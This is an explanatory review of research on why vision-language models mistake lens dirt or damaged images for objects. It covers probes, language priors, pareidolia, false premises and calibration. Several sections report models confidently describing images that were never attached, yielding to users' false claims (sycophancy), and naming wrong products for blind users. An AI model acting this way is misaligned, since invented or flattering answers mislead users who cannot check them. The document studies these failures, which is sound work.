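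A linear probe can show what information an encoder keeps. It is a very simple classifier, trained on labelled examples to predict the answer to one question using only the vectors inside a model. If it succeeds, the vectors contain the information in a form that is easy to read out.

In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) used such probes to explain surprising failures on BlindTest, their set of seven tasks with simple drawings. The tasks included deciding whether two circles overlap and which letter of a word has a red ring around it. Four leading models of the time averaged 58%, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 78%. The models did much better when the shapes were farther apart. Image size made little difference on the circle and line tasks, so shrinking the images was probably not the main cause of failure there.

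The probe results suggest that the failure comes after the image is encoded. The researchers probed the encoders of two small open models on two tasks, judging whether two circles overlap and counting the crossings of two lines. The probes were right at least 99% of the time. The models' own answers were right on 73% and 84% of the circle questions and on only 33% and 38% of the line questions, where guessing would score 33%. The encoders had kept information about the gap between two circles, which captions hardly ever mention, but the language models failed to use it.

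In a later revision, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues added Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 73%, and a version of it that reasons at length before answering, which scored 72%. All these models have newer successors, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026) still uses BlindTest tasks, so the tasks were presumably not yet trivial for every model.

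Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suspect that the order of processing is partly to blame. In the common design, the encoder processes the image without using the question, so it produces the same vectors whether a user asks about an object or about dirt. *Are VLMs Really Blind* (2024) tries to work around this by first asking the model for a caption based on keywords from the question, such as "count, intersections, circles". But the caption comes from the same vectors, so it can only help with information that the encoder has kept.

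### From the encoder to the answer

In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) made the same kind of comparison with a wider range of models and tasks. They examined seven open models, four of which contain a language model that writes answers. In these four, they placed probes after the encoder, after the projection (the component that converts the encoder's vectors for the language model) and at the language model's output. They also scored the written answers, which the models chose from a list.

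The tasks were to name everyday objects, dog breeds and bird species, to count up to four objects, and to decide whether one object was left of, right of, above or below another. When the researchers shuffled the labels and retrained the probes, accuracy dropped to low levels, so the probes had not simply learned the tasks on their own. The table gives the results for the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, a widely used open model.

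| Task | Probe after encoder | Probe after projection | Probe at language model's output | Written answer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 96.8% | 95.8% | 91.1% | 90.2% | 6.6% |
| Dog breeds | 91.9% | 88.7% | 25.9% | 19.9% | 6.6% |
| Bird species | 92.2% | 87.3% | 34.1% | 34.6% | 6.6% |
| Counting | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% | 25% |
| Position | 50.2% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 25% |

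The projection loses little information. For dog breeds, nearly all of the drop comes in the language model, which leaves plenty of evidence unused. The model's lack of labelled examples for this exact task doesn't explain the drop, because the probe at the language model's output was trained on such examples and still reached only 26%.

Chandhok and colleagues attribute the drop to the later stage of training, when developers train the projection and the language model together. Only 0.17% of the examples LLaVA used at this stage were about dog breeds. A larger language model helped somewhat. In LLaVA-NEXT, a newer model, the share of correct written answers about dog breeds rose from 31% in the smallest version to 49% in the largest, while the accuracy of the probe after the encoder stayed near 91%.

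Position follows the opposite pattern. The encoder represents it poorly, but LLaVA-1.5's written answers are better than the probe on its encoder. Chandhok and colleagues suggest that the captions used to train such encoders seldom describe position (about 0.2% of one large collection), while about 35% of LLaVA-1.5's later training examples do. An encoder can therefore represent something rarely mentioned in captions either poorly, as with position, or well, as with the gap between two circles.

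It is unclear how well encoders represent lens dirt. If an encoder represents it as well as dog breeds, more dirty-lens photographs in the later stage of training might be enough to make the model use the evidence. If it represents dirt as poorly as position, developers might also have to improve the encoder. A probe on clean and dirty photographs could settle this, but nobody appears to have published one. OpenAI and Google do not release the internal vectors of their commercial models, so outsiders could only run the probe on open models.

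### Noise, blur and silhouettes

Chandhok and colleagues also added noise, blur and artificial snow to photographs of everyday objects. LLaVA-NEXT's accuracy fell from 97.3% to 89.7% on the probe after the encoder, from 96.6% to 88.2% on the probe after the projection, and from 94.1% to 87.3% in its written answers. For LLaVA-1.5, accuracy fell by 6.0 percentage points on the encoder probe but only 2.8 in the written answers.

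The researchers point out that the written answers may look more robust only because they used less of the visual detail in the first place. The models also only had to name the object, not the damage, so a correct answer of "cat" for a noisy picture doesn't show whether the model used any evidence of the noise.

Another experiment in the same study used images that were more like a dust mark. The researchers blacked out each object so that only its silhouette remained. InstructBLIP, another of the open models, correctly named 60% of the original objects, 42% of the silhouettes against their original background, and 19% of the silhouettes against plain white. When an object had no visible detail, the model relied heavily on the background to identify it.

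Guessing what a shape without detail is from its background is usually sensible, since a dark shape on a road probably is a car. A dust shadow also lacks detail, so against a sky the same habit would lead a model to guess a balloon, a drone or a bird. The study did not include marks that came from the camera, so applying its findings to dust shadows is an inference.

### Asking models to name the fault

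Some benchmarks directly test whether models can tell what is wrong with a picture. *Q-Bench+* (2024), an early one, includes questions about visual quality in single images and pairs. *Visual Distortion Detection in UGC Images Using Large Multimodal Models* (2026) requires models to give the coordinates of each fault in users' photographs, which is close to what someone with a smudged picture needs. Its eight types of fault include blur, noise and compression, but not dirt or flare.

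*DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar, 2026) tested 18 models on 13,500 images, made by applying 27 types of distortion at five strengths to 100 photographs. For each image, the models had to choose the correct type and strength from four options. The best model, the open Qwen3.5 27B, was right 61.9% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 51.6% of the time. Three people with experience in imaging answered a sample of 256 questions. They averaged 60.2% individually and reached 65.7% by majority vote. So the task is hard for people too, and the best model did about as well as one experienced person.

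Much of the difficulty was in judging strength. The three people chose the right type 83.6% of the time but the right strength only 69.9% of the time. Someone asking about a smudge only needs to know the type, so the overall scores probably understate how well models could identify it.

GPT-5.4 had particular trouble with faint distortions, scoring 38.4% at the mildest level and 72.9% at the strongest. This is consistent with missing faint dust marks, but faintness isn't an obstacle for every model. Qwen3.5 27B scored 64.7% at the mildest level and did worse at the middle strengths. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the score in four of the five pairs of models that Goyal and colleagues compared.

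The wording of the questions limits what we can conclude about lens dirt from these scores. The DistortBench question, "What type of distortion has been applied to this image", reveals that something is wrong with the picture, whereas the woman at the harbour asked what the object was. A model might pass the benchmark and still fail to mention dust to her, because a model that can recognise a fault when asked will not necessarily consider one unprompted. The distortions are also artificial, and they don't include dirt or flare.

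### Pareidolia in models

Pareidolia is the tendency to see meaningful forms in random or ambiguous patterns, such as faces in clouds, electrical sockets or wood grain. Measurements of it in models are nearly all about faces, and they don't show a general tendency that would explain why a model mistakes a grey patch for a balloon.

Face detectors are less prone to pareidolia than people. *Seeing Faces in Things* (2024) introduced a collection of photographs of objects in which people see faces and found that detectors respond to far fewer of them. Training a detector on animal faces as well closed about half of the gap. *Diamonds in the Sky* (2026), a paper on animal shapes in clouds, notes that recognition models do best on well-defined objects with clear boundaries. A soft dust mark should therefore often go undetected.

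Some encoders impose patterns of their own on meaningless input. In *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) fed images of random noise to DINOv2 and DINOv3, two families of encoders that learn from pictures without captions. Neighbouring patches of noise are unrelated, but the encoders' vectors still formed smooth or regular patterns across the image. When the researchers weakened these patterns in the vectors for ordinary photographs, a standard method for finding objects from the vectors worked much better. The patterns don't depict anything, though, and the study did not test whether they would lead a chatbot to name an object.

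In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) tested models' answers using 400 illusory faces from the same collection, all of which people had judged to be non-human, such as animal or cartoon faces. They showed six models each face, a piece of background from the same photograph, a version of the face cut into small tiles and shuffled, and a flat patch of the face's average colour. The models had to label each image as a human face, an animal face, a cartoon face, an alien face or "none of the above". The table shows how often three models that write text output "human".

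| Model | Illusory face | Background | Shuffled face | Flat colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59% | 12% | 25% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51% | 52% | 59% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL called about half of the illusory faces human, but only LLaVA-1.5's answers depended on the face. It answered "human" less often as the face disappeared. This resembles human pareidolia, except that people had not seen these faces as human. Qwen2-VL answered "human" just as often for pieces of background, and always for an empty patch.

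A flat patch is more like a dust shadow in a clear sky than a face in wood grain is. Chen and colleagues also asked the three models to describe 20 flat patches without a list of options. SmolVLM described a solid colour and LLaVA-1.5 a wall, but Qwen2-VL described a person in all 20 cases, for example one standing in a room with a white wall. A model can therefore describe in detail something the image gives no evidence for, though this depends strongly on the model.

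All three models are small, and newer commercial ones may behave differently. The patches also filled the whole image, whereas a dust mark appears within a photograph, and its surroundings may help or mislead the model.

The answers also depended on the options offered. When the researchers gave only the category names, without explaining that these referred to kinds of face, Qwen2-VL called none of the flat patches human. CLIP, which compares an image with several texts and picks the closest, labelled 84% to 98% of strongly blurred faces and similarly degraded images as human when the alternative was "none of the above". When the alternatives included concrete descriptions, such as a texture or pattern that is not a face, it chose those for most of the blurred images.

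Finally, Chen and colleagues repeated the request for a description without attaching an image. Qwen2-VL described the same person in the same words, so the flat patches had contributed nothing to its answer.

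## Why does the model name an object, and why does it sound sure?

Qwen2-VL described the same person whether it was given a flat patch of colour or no image at all, so its words must have come from the request and from what it had learned in training. The same thing probably happens to a lesser degree with a dust mark. The photograph shows a round grey patch but doesn't establish what caused it, and the model fills in the rest from patterns it learned from text.

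### How a language prior fills the gap

A language prior is the model's expectation, learned from text, of which answer usually follows a question, whatever the image shows. Models don't weigh this prior against the picture in an explicit step, but Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how the two combine:

P(answer | image, question) ∝ P(image | answer) × P(answer | question)

The left side is the probability of an answer given the image and the question. P(image | answer) measures how well the picture fits that answer, P(answer | question) is the language prior, and ∝ means "proportional to".

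Suppose the grey patch over the harbour fits a balloon and a dust shadow equally well, but in the training text "balloon" follows questions about objects in the sky 20 times as often as "dust" does (an invented figure). The model will then favour the balloon by 20 to 1, even if dust causes nine out of ten such patches. If a rope shows through the patch, which is, say, 100 times as likely with dust as with a balloon, the odds become 5 to 1 in favour of dust, but only if evidence of the rope remains after the image is shrunk and the language model uses it.

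### Descriptions of pictures that nobody attached

In the extreme case, models describe a picture they were never given. For *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, birds and licence plates, and sent them to models without any images. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and related versions, all of which now have successors. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. GPT-5 judged the answers, counting one as an invention, or "mirage", if it mentioned neither a missing image nor any uncertainty.

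One question was which celestial object the image showed. Gemini 3 Pro answered Mars and described a white polar ice cap, GPT-4.1 answered Saturn because of its rings, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the Moon.

Testers often instruct models to base their statements on the visual evidence. When the picture was missing, that instruction made models more likely to describe one anyway, and most then did so 90% to 100% of the time. In ordinary chat interfaces, the models noticed the missing picture more often, but they invented pictures at similar rates when a line was added saying that the message had one attachment.

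Such guessing can also inflate test scores. When four models took six widely used benchmarks without the images, they kept on average 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean, which involves running every model without images, deleting each question that any of them answered correctly, and comparing the models on the rest. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, this removed 77% of the 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% on the full test to 15.4% on the remaining questions.

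Part of that fall comes from the method, because B-Clean also deletes questions that a model got right by luck. With five options per question, at least one of three models guessing independently would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions. But luck doesn't explain the whole fall, because GPT-5.1 answered 44% of the questions correctly without images, more than twice the 20% expected from guessing.

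B-Clean fixes tests but doesn't help people using a chatbot. For systems in use, Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing each answer with the one the model gives without the image. If the two hardly differ, the image probably contributed little.

The woman at the harbour did attach a photograph, so her case is different. But models can write convincing visual detail from a question alone, which is another reason to distrust the remark about the missing wings.

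### Why answers survive when the evidence is gone

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on real pictures with parts of the visual evidence removed. Their main test was POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a photograph. When they deleted a random 75% of the encoder's vectors, the accuracy of two smaller models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL-4B, fell by only about 3%. With no image, nearly all the models fell to chance, about 50%, so these models did use the pictures.

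The scores stay fairly high partly because the vectors overlap, so the remaining quarter of them can still describe much of the scene. Many of the questions also need only a rough impression of the scene.

To see how much the object itself mattered, Lan and colleagues blacked out its pixels. InternVL3-8B confirmed the object in 97% of the original pictures and 80% of the altered ones. The black shape kept the object's outline, so the model may have reasonably inferred the object from that. When the researchers blacked out the whole rectangle around the object, which also hid the outline, the model confirmed the object in 57% of the pictures.

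They then used Gemini 3 to replace the object with an unrelated one. The right answer was now "no", but the six models in this test still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases. Their answers depended partly on the surroundings, which still suggested the missing object.

An answer can also become less probable without changing the model's accuracy, which depends only on which answer wins. Lan and colleagues therefore measured log p(yes) − log p(no), where p is the probability the model gives to each word. If p(yes) fell from 98% to 60%, for example, the difference would shrink from 3.9 to 0.4, but the model would still answer "yes". In the experiment, the difference shrank when the researchers covered or replaced the object, but it often stayed above zero.

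### What the surroundings suggest

If the surroundings can make a model name an object that is no longer in the image, they can presumably also make it name one that was never there. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tested this, along with the reverse case of a real object in an unlikely place. GPT-4o, for instance, missed a train in an office and reported a sports ball on a baseball field that had none.

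The benchmark has 1,000 questions about objects that are present and 1,000 about objects that are absent. Li and colleagues chose present objects that GPT-4o rated as unlikely when given only a list of the other things in the scene. They used CLIP to find absent objects that would suit a very similar picture. They checked 300 questions by hand and found errors in 2%.

To measure the effect of context, they compared these questions with others about randomly chosen objects. When the object was in the image, GPT-4o missed 14% of the random objects and 20% of those unlikely in the scene. When the object was absent, it wrongly confirmed 14% of the random objects and 28% of those that fitted the scene. For InternVL3-9B, misses rose from 19% to 31% and false confirmations from 2% to 18%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

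Both effects could contribute to the lens-dirt error, because a bird, a drone or a balloon fits a harbour sky and dust doesn't belong to any scene. But ORIC tests whether models can tell if a named object of a real kind is present, so extending its findings from a baseball field to a dust mark is an inference.

### Why an unusual object?

If models favour what fits the scene, as ORIC suggests, a chatbot should call the grey patch in the harbour photo a gull. That makes it harder to explain why it would choose a weather balloon, or even a UFO.

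The model may usually choose a common object, such as a gull. Calling a dust shadow "a gull" is just as wrong as calling it "a weather balloon", but people are less likely to post that mistake on Reddit. The shape of the patch also limits the choice. A round grey blob has no wings, so it doesn't look much like a gull, and a balloon is a fairly ordinary answer for something round in the sky.

Another reason is that a language prior reflects what people write, which can differ greatly from what usually happens. Asadi and colleagues have suggestive evidence from medicine. They asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, including a skin mole and a heart trace, without attaching an image, and repeated each request 200 times. "Normal" was among the most common single results, but diseases together clearly outnumbered it, including melanoma and a severe type of heart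 attack.

Text about marks in the sky may be skewed toward cases where there was something to see, because people rarely write about an empty sky. Medical data can be skewed in a similar way. Most moles are harmless, but people who ask for a diagnosis often have a reason to worry, and published medical images tend to show disease.

The model in that experiment was also asked for a "final diagnosis", which may have encouraged it to find a disease. The wording of a question can therefore contribute to the error, and so can the user's attitude and any resemblance to well-known pictures.

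### Questions that take an object for granted

"What is this object?" is a leading question when the mark is dust, because it assumes there is an object. In *PVFH-Bench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a more specific false premise. For each of 258 photographs, they used an AI model to pick a visible object and a similar-looking one that was absent, such as a newspaper and a magazine. They then asked four kinds of question.

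| Question | Example | Correct response | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a visible object there? | Is there a newspaper? | Yes | 97.4% |
| Is the absent lookalike there? | Is there a magazine? | No | 77.8% |
| Where is some other absent object? | Where is the television? | Point out that it is absent | 72.8% |
| Where is the absent lookalike? | Where is the magazine? | Point out that it is absent | 43.5% |

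The averages cover ten models, five of which Wang and colleagues ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models were much better at saying the magazine wasn't there when asked directly than when a question assumed it was. They often accepted that assumption.

Some of these failures may be less serious than they look. Someone who is asked where the magazine is might point to the newspaper, assuming the questioner used the wrong word. The scoring counts that answer as an error.

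Reasoning made the models more likely to accept the premise. For the five models tested with and without reasoning, accuracy on questions about the lookalike's position fell from 60.9% to 40.2% when they reasoned. The best of them, Qwen3.5-Plus, fell from 74.8% to 36.8%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model builds its reasoning on the false premise and treats weak visual cues as support for it. A chatbot that reasons at length about a grey patch could, for example, take the blurred edge as a sign of distance.

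Training may teach models to accept such premises. *Describe, Don't Ask* (2026) examines a training collection in which every question is about an object that is in the picture, so a model trained this way never has to reject a question. In the paper's examples, several such models described features of a bicycle when the picture showed only a scooter, while a version trained to write descriptions identified the scooter and rejected the question. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

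The woman's question assumes less than the questions in these tests, because she didn't name an object. That may make her assumption harder to reject. A model can compare "magazine" with the picture and find a mismatch, but "object" fits almost anything with an outline.

### Agreeing with the user

A user's excitement might also influence the answer. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy "sycophancy." In one example from *PENDULUM* (2025), a benchmark for sycophancy with images, two models correctly counted three soccer players in a picture, but both answered two when the prompt hinted that there were two. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark of ten tasks in which models often favored the user's words over the picture, especially when the user sounded assertive.

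An experiment with drawings suggests when a user's claim has the most influence. In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) showed Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 new drawings of 25 famous illusions. In one, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. He also made control versions without the features that cause each illusion.

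In one condition, the prompt falsely stated that a particular line was slightly longer, then asked which line looked longer. On the controls, 84% of Sonnet's answers that named a line agreed with the false statement. On the illusions, the line described as longer was always the one that normally looks shorter, and between 81% and 87% of the answers that named a line contradicted the statement.

So Sonnet mostly followed the false claim when the picture gave no reason to prefer either line, and mostly resisted it when the picture did. A grey patch in an empty sky is more like the picture that gave no reason, because it contains little to contradict a user who writes "I think I caught a UFO!" The wording in Watanabe's test also encouraged the models to name a line. Haiku with thinking turned off tended to choose the line the statement had not named.

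None of these experiments varied the user's excitement. They tested specific hints, such as a number or the longer of two lines, and an excited user may not give one. The results are more relevant if the user suggests "UFO" or "drone".

A model's tendency to agree with the user can also affect how it describes the picture. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) measures whether a model's description of the image changes under pressure, as well as whether its reasoning adopts the user's suggestion. The user would find this change hard to notice, because the description would seem to support the suggestion independently.

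### Resemblance to famous pictures

A model may also associate a mark with pictures that people have written about at length. *The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) tested this with "illusion-illusions", altered versions of ten famous illusions with the trick removed. For example, two lines look unequal because they are, and a picture based on the duck-rabbit drawing shows an ordinary duck.

Ullman gave eight models the original illusions, the altered versions and simple control images. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro Vision recognised the real illusions best, but they also treated most of the altered versions, and even some of the controls, as illusions. When he added the words "In the following visual illusion" to the questions, these three models reported all or nearly all of the altered versions as illusions, despite differences that are obvious to people.

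He suggests that the models matched the pictures to similar ones from their training. The other five models made this error less often, but that isn't a sign of better vision, because they did poorly in general.

Watanabe's results show that current models have improved, but the problem remains for some questions. When he asked which line was longer, Sonnet gave the illusion answer at most 0.6% of the time, and it could detect real differences of 10% in the same kinds of drawing. But when he asked how some figures looked, the models gave the illusion answer even for the controls. They reported movement or shimmering in 94% to 100% of answers about controls for two motion illusions, and a triangle in 90% to 100% of answers about a control designed not to suggest one. For these figures, the overall shape was apparently enough to produce the well-known answer.

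By the same process, a pale disc over a roof could lead a model to a UFO story if many similar pictures in its training data came with such stories. Without a count of how many did, this explanation remains a guess. The resemblance could also help the model avoid the mistake, because much of what people write about such pictures is sceptical. When Franco showed ChatGPT whole UFO photographs, it leaned towards calling them fake, and many web pages about flash "orbs" explain that they are dust.

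### How sure models say they are

The harbour answer expresses certainty only through its tone. Researchers can also ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage and compare that with how often it is right. Calibration is how closely the two match. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence.

A common measure, the expected calibration error, groups answers by stated confidence. It is the average gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 70% are right, and 40 answers with 70% confidence, of which 60% are right. The gaps are 20 and 10 points, so the error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16 points.

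In *Know What You do not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) applied this measure to GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, all now several generations old. They used 36 pictures with easy questions, 29 with hard questions and 13 with counting tasks. They degraded each picture with noise, blur or heavy JPEG compression at five strengths and checked more than 3,700 answers by hand.

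The models usually stated a confidence between 80% and 100%. As the images became more damaged, the models' accuracy fell faster than their confidence, most clearly on the hard questions. For example, GPT-4 Vision was 95% confident when it correctly found a tag on a sheep's ear. After the researchers added some noise to the image, it was 95% confident that there was nothing unusual on the sheep.

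In the counting tasks, the models had to give ranges that should contain the true number 95% of the time. Usually, fewer than 25% of the ranges did. Some of the models' best guesses were close, but the ranges around them were too narrow.

Borszukovszki and colleagues also found that models sometimes mistook a noisy photograph for a pointillist painting, a picture made of small coloured dots. This closely resembles the lens-dirt error, because the models attributed a fault in the image to its subject.

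GPT-4 Vision was the best calibrated of the three models, probably in part because it refused to answer many of the hard questions. The accuracy figures exclude refusals, so a question it declined could not count as a confident wrong answer.

Newer evidence comes from the shrinking difference that Lan and colleagues measured between the probabilities of "yes" and "no". It suggests that a model can become less sure of an answer without changing it. The same could happen with a name. If a model gives "balloon" a probability of 30%, "drone" 25%, "bird" 25% and "dust" 20%, its most likely answer is "a balloon", even though the other options add up to 70%. The user will see only that name unless the model has been trained to mention the alternatives.

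### When a guess pays

Many tests encourage guessing because a wrong answer scores no lower than an admission of ignorance. Suppose a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I cannot tell" both earn nothing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses outscores one that admits ignorance. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, the same guess loses 0.8 points on average, and guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

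Some tests don't even let the model decline to answer. Asadi and colleagues instructed the model to select exactly one answer in several of their benchmark runs, and POPE and ORIC accept only "yes" or "no". If developers train or choose models by these scores, they will favour models that always answer.

Human ratings may have the same effect. Borszukovszki and colleagues suggest that models learn confident language because raters reward answers that sound confident, but they did not test this. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) links sycophancy to raters who prefer agreeable answers, citing earlier work on text-only models.

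### When models do hedge

A comparison of older and newer models shows that developers can reduce this tendency. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) asked nine open models 1,000 questions each, but replaced the pictures with plain black ones. Two models from the newer Qwen3-VL family refused to answer or pointed out the black image in 93% to 98% of cases. Pixtral-12B, from another developer, gave a definite answer to 72% of the questions.

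A linear probe could tell black images from normal ones with at least 99% accuracy in every model, so failure to detect the black image doesn't explain such answers. Making the model larger didn't fix the problem either. In the older Qwen2.5-VL family, the larger version detected the black image but still invented an answer in 40.1% of cases, compared with 25.5% for the smaller version. Hong and Quan attribute the improvement in Qwen3-VL to its later training. Earlier versions of their paper counted many explicit refusals as invented answers, an error they have since corrected.

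Lan and colleagues found a more uneven pattern when they added "unknown" as a third option to the yes-or-no questions. With heavy noise over the picture, Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" 81% of the time and Gemma-3-12B 78% of the time. When black covered three quarters of the picture, they chose it only 5% and 9% of the time, and with no image at all, neither model ever chose it. Under heavy noise, four of the other five models chose it at most 3% of the time.

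These two models hedged when the damage was obvious across the whole picture, but hardly at all when evidence was missing. A photograph with one dust mark looks normal everywhere else, so a model may hedge less.

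## How do models perform on degraded photographs?

In most controlled tests of damaged pictures, researchers ask the model about the scene rather than the damage. For example, a model receives a blurred photograph of a can and has to name what is in the can. Such tests can show how accurately models answer from poor images and whether they mention the poor quality. How much the results tell us about lens dirt depends on the kind of damage and on what the researchers counted as an error.

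### Photographs by blind and low-vision people

Many blind people use chatbots to identify products at home, and their photographs often have faults that they can't see. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 1,859 of these photographs, each showing one product, such as a can of soup or a box of medicine. The faults occurred naturally, which is rare in this kind of research.

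The photographs came from VizWiz, a collection in which five paid workers described each picture and marked its faults. In 1,130 of the photographs, at least four workers had marked a fault, usually blur, rotation or bad framing (part of the product is cut off). The other 729 had no faults. Garg and colleagues left out pictures that most of the workers could not describe and those in which they could not identify the product themselves. Unlike the photograph of the grey patch over the harbour, every picture in the test therefore contained enough evidence for a person to identify the product, sometimes with an online search.

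The researchers checked all 7,436 descriptions by hand. A description counted as correct only if it gave the right product, brand and variety, so "a can of beans" was not enough.

| Fault | Photographs | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
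| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Several faults | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |
| All faulty photographs | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |

The models recognised most of the products in good photographs but often gave a specific wrong name when the photograph was bad. GPT-4.1 correctly identified a blurred can of light red kidney beans, but Gemini described the same can as Dole sliced strawberries in syrup, with a blue logo and a picture of the strawberries. When the brand name on a blue 12-pack of Sprite Zero was out of frame, GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper Zero and the other three models called it Pepsi. Molmo described the yellow lid of a tea capsule as part of a box of Land O'Lakes butter and included the company's address as text on the package.

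These answers seem to come from a language prior, but the instructions may also have contributed. Garg and colleagues told the models to identify the brand and variety and to avoid vague language, so the study can't show how often the models would have expressed uncertainty without those instructions.

Small differences between photographs could greatly affect the results. All four models failed on a blurred, sideways picture of a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, that cut off half of the "M". Three of them succeeded on a nearly identical picture that included the whole letter.

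Blur is the fault most like the effect of a dirty phone lens. Some of the blurred photographs may have come from greasy lenses, but the workers did not record what caused the blur. They could also mark a picture as obstructed, too dark or too bright, but only 12 photographs had one of these as their sole fault, which was too few to analyze.

In every example above, the model misnamed a real product. None of the models mistook the blur itself for an object, so these are not cases of the lens-dirt error. Both errors are dangerous mainly because the user has no easy way to check the answer. In the same study's survey of 86 blind and low-vision people, more than half said they rarely or never asked a sighted person to verify such a description. One said an AI tool had identified canned pears as peaches, to which her husband is severely allergic.

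### Driving scenes with water on the lens

Most other studies start with clean images and damage them with software. Each controlled type of damage is called a corruption. Researchers can then compare every damaged image with its clean original, though the damage may not look like anything a real camera produces.

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced DriveBench, a test with questions about street scenes filmed from a car. The questions ask, for example, whether a vehicle ahead is turning or what the car should do next. Twelve models answered them under 17 settings: clean images, images with each of 15 corruptions, and black images that left only the text of the question.

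Two of the corruptions imitate something on the lens. "Water Splash" lays transparent circular droplets over the image and then blurs it. "Lens Obstacle" blurs the image inside an ellipse of random size and position. Neither reproduces a dust shadow. Unlike the dirt in Gu and colleagues' formula, Lens Obstacle removes scene detail and keeps the brightness about the same, so it is closer to a water droplet or a thick smear.

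Xie and colleagues had another model, GPT-3.5, grade the answers from 0 to 100 according to written criteria. On questions about what the car should do, GPT-4o averaged 75.8 with clean images, 75.4 with corrupted ones and 73.2 with black ones. People's scores on multiple-choice questions about the car's own movement fell from 69.5 with clean images to 54.1 with corrupted ones, so the corruptions did remove useful evidence.

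A model can get a decent grade without usable images, as in one example with heavy water splash. When asked for the important objects in the scene, most of the models shown listed traffic lights and pedestrians, although neither was visible in the damaged pictures. The original scene did include a red light and a person on a bicycle. Similar things appear on most streets, so a general answer about city traffic was partly right, and three of the four models received about 60 points.

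In the same example, GPT-4o also described the road as wet. The reference answer lists only road users and the red light, so it doesn't show whether this was true. If the road was dry, GPT-4o had mistaken water on the lens for water in the scene, an error much like the lens-dirt one. In another example, GPT-4o looked at a picture with motion blur added by software and concluded that the car was driving fast. Xie and colleagues think the blur led to this conclusion. The car was driving fast, so the answer got full marks, even though the blur was no evidence of speed.

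### How a skewed set of answers hides the failure

A model that ignores the pictures can also look robust if most questions have the same answer. In DriveLM, the dataset Xie and colleagues took their questions from, "going straight" is the correct answer to 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the car's own movement. A model that always gives this answer scores 78.6% whether the images are clean, the lens is covered in mud, or there is no image at all.

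Suppose a second model does use the pictures and scores 85% on clean ones and 70% on muddy ones (invented figures). Its score drops 15 points on muddy pictures, while the first model's score doesn't drop and is higher than the second's on those pictures. Someone who looked only at these numbers would choose the first model, which never uses the camera.

Xie and colleagues therefore selected scenes so that the answers were more evenly distributed. On the four-option questions about the car's movement, GPT-4o scored 25.5% with clean images and 24.0% with black ones. Guessing would score about 25%, so damaging the images could hardly lower the model's score. People scored 69.5% on clean images, so the questions were answerable.

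The results varied more for questions about how another road user was moving, which have three options. GPT-4o scored 59.0% with clean images and 59.5% with black ones, while people scored 93.3% with clean images. GPT-4o could do better than chance without a picture because each question gives the object's position and the camera that filmed it, and an object straight ahead is often moving ahead. But the largest Qwen2-VL model fell from 60.0% with clean images to 23.5% with black ones, which is worse than chance. It may often have declined to answer, which would be the right response to a black image but would count as an error.

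Xie and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5, one of the smaller models, answered "going ahead" under every type of image corruption. Its larger version scored exactly 50.0% with both clean and black images, which suggests that "going ahead" was the right answer to about half of these questions.

### Do the models notice the damage?

Xie and colleagues also asked the models which corruption an image had. GPT-4o chose the right answer for 57.2% of the images with changes in weather or lighting, but for only 29.3% of those with water splash or a lens obstacle. InternVL2 did best on these two lens corruptions, with 50.8% right. All the models tested are now old, but this is one of the few measurements of whether a model can recognise that something is on the lens.

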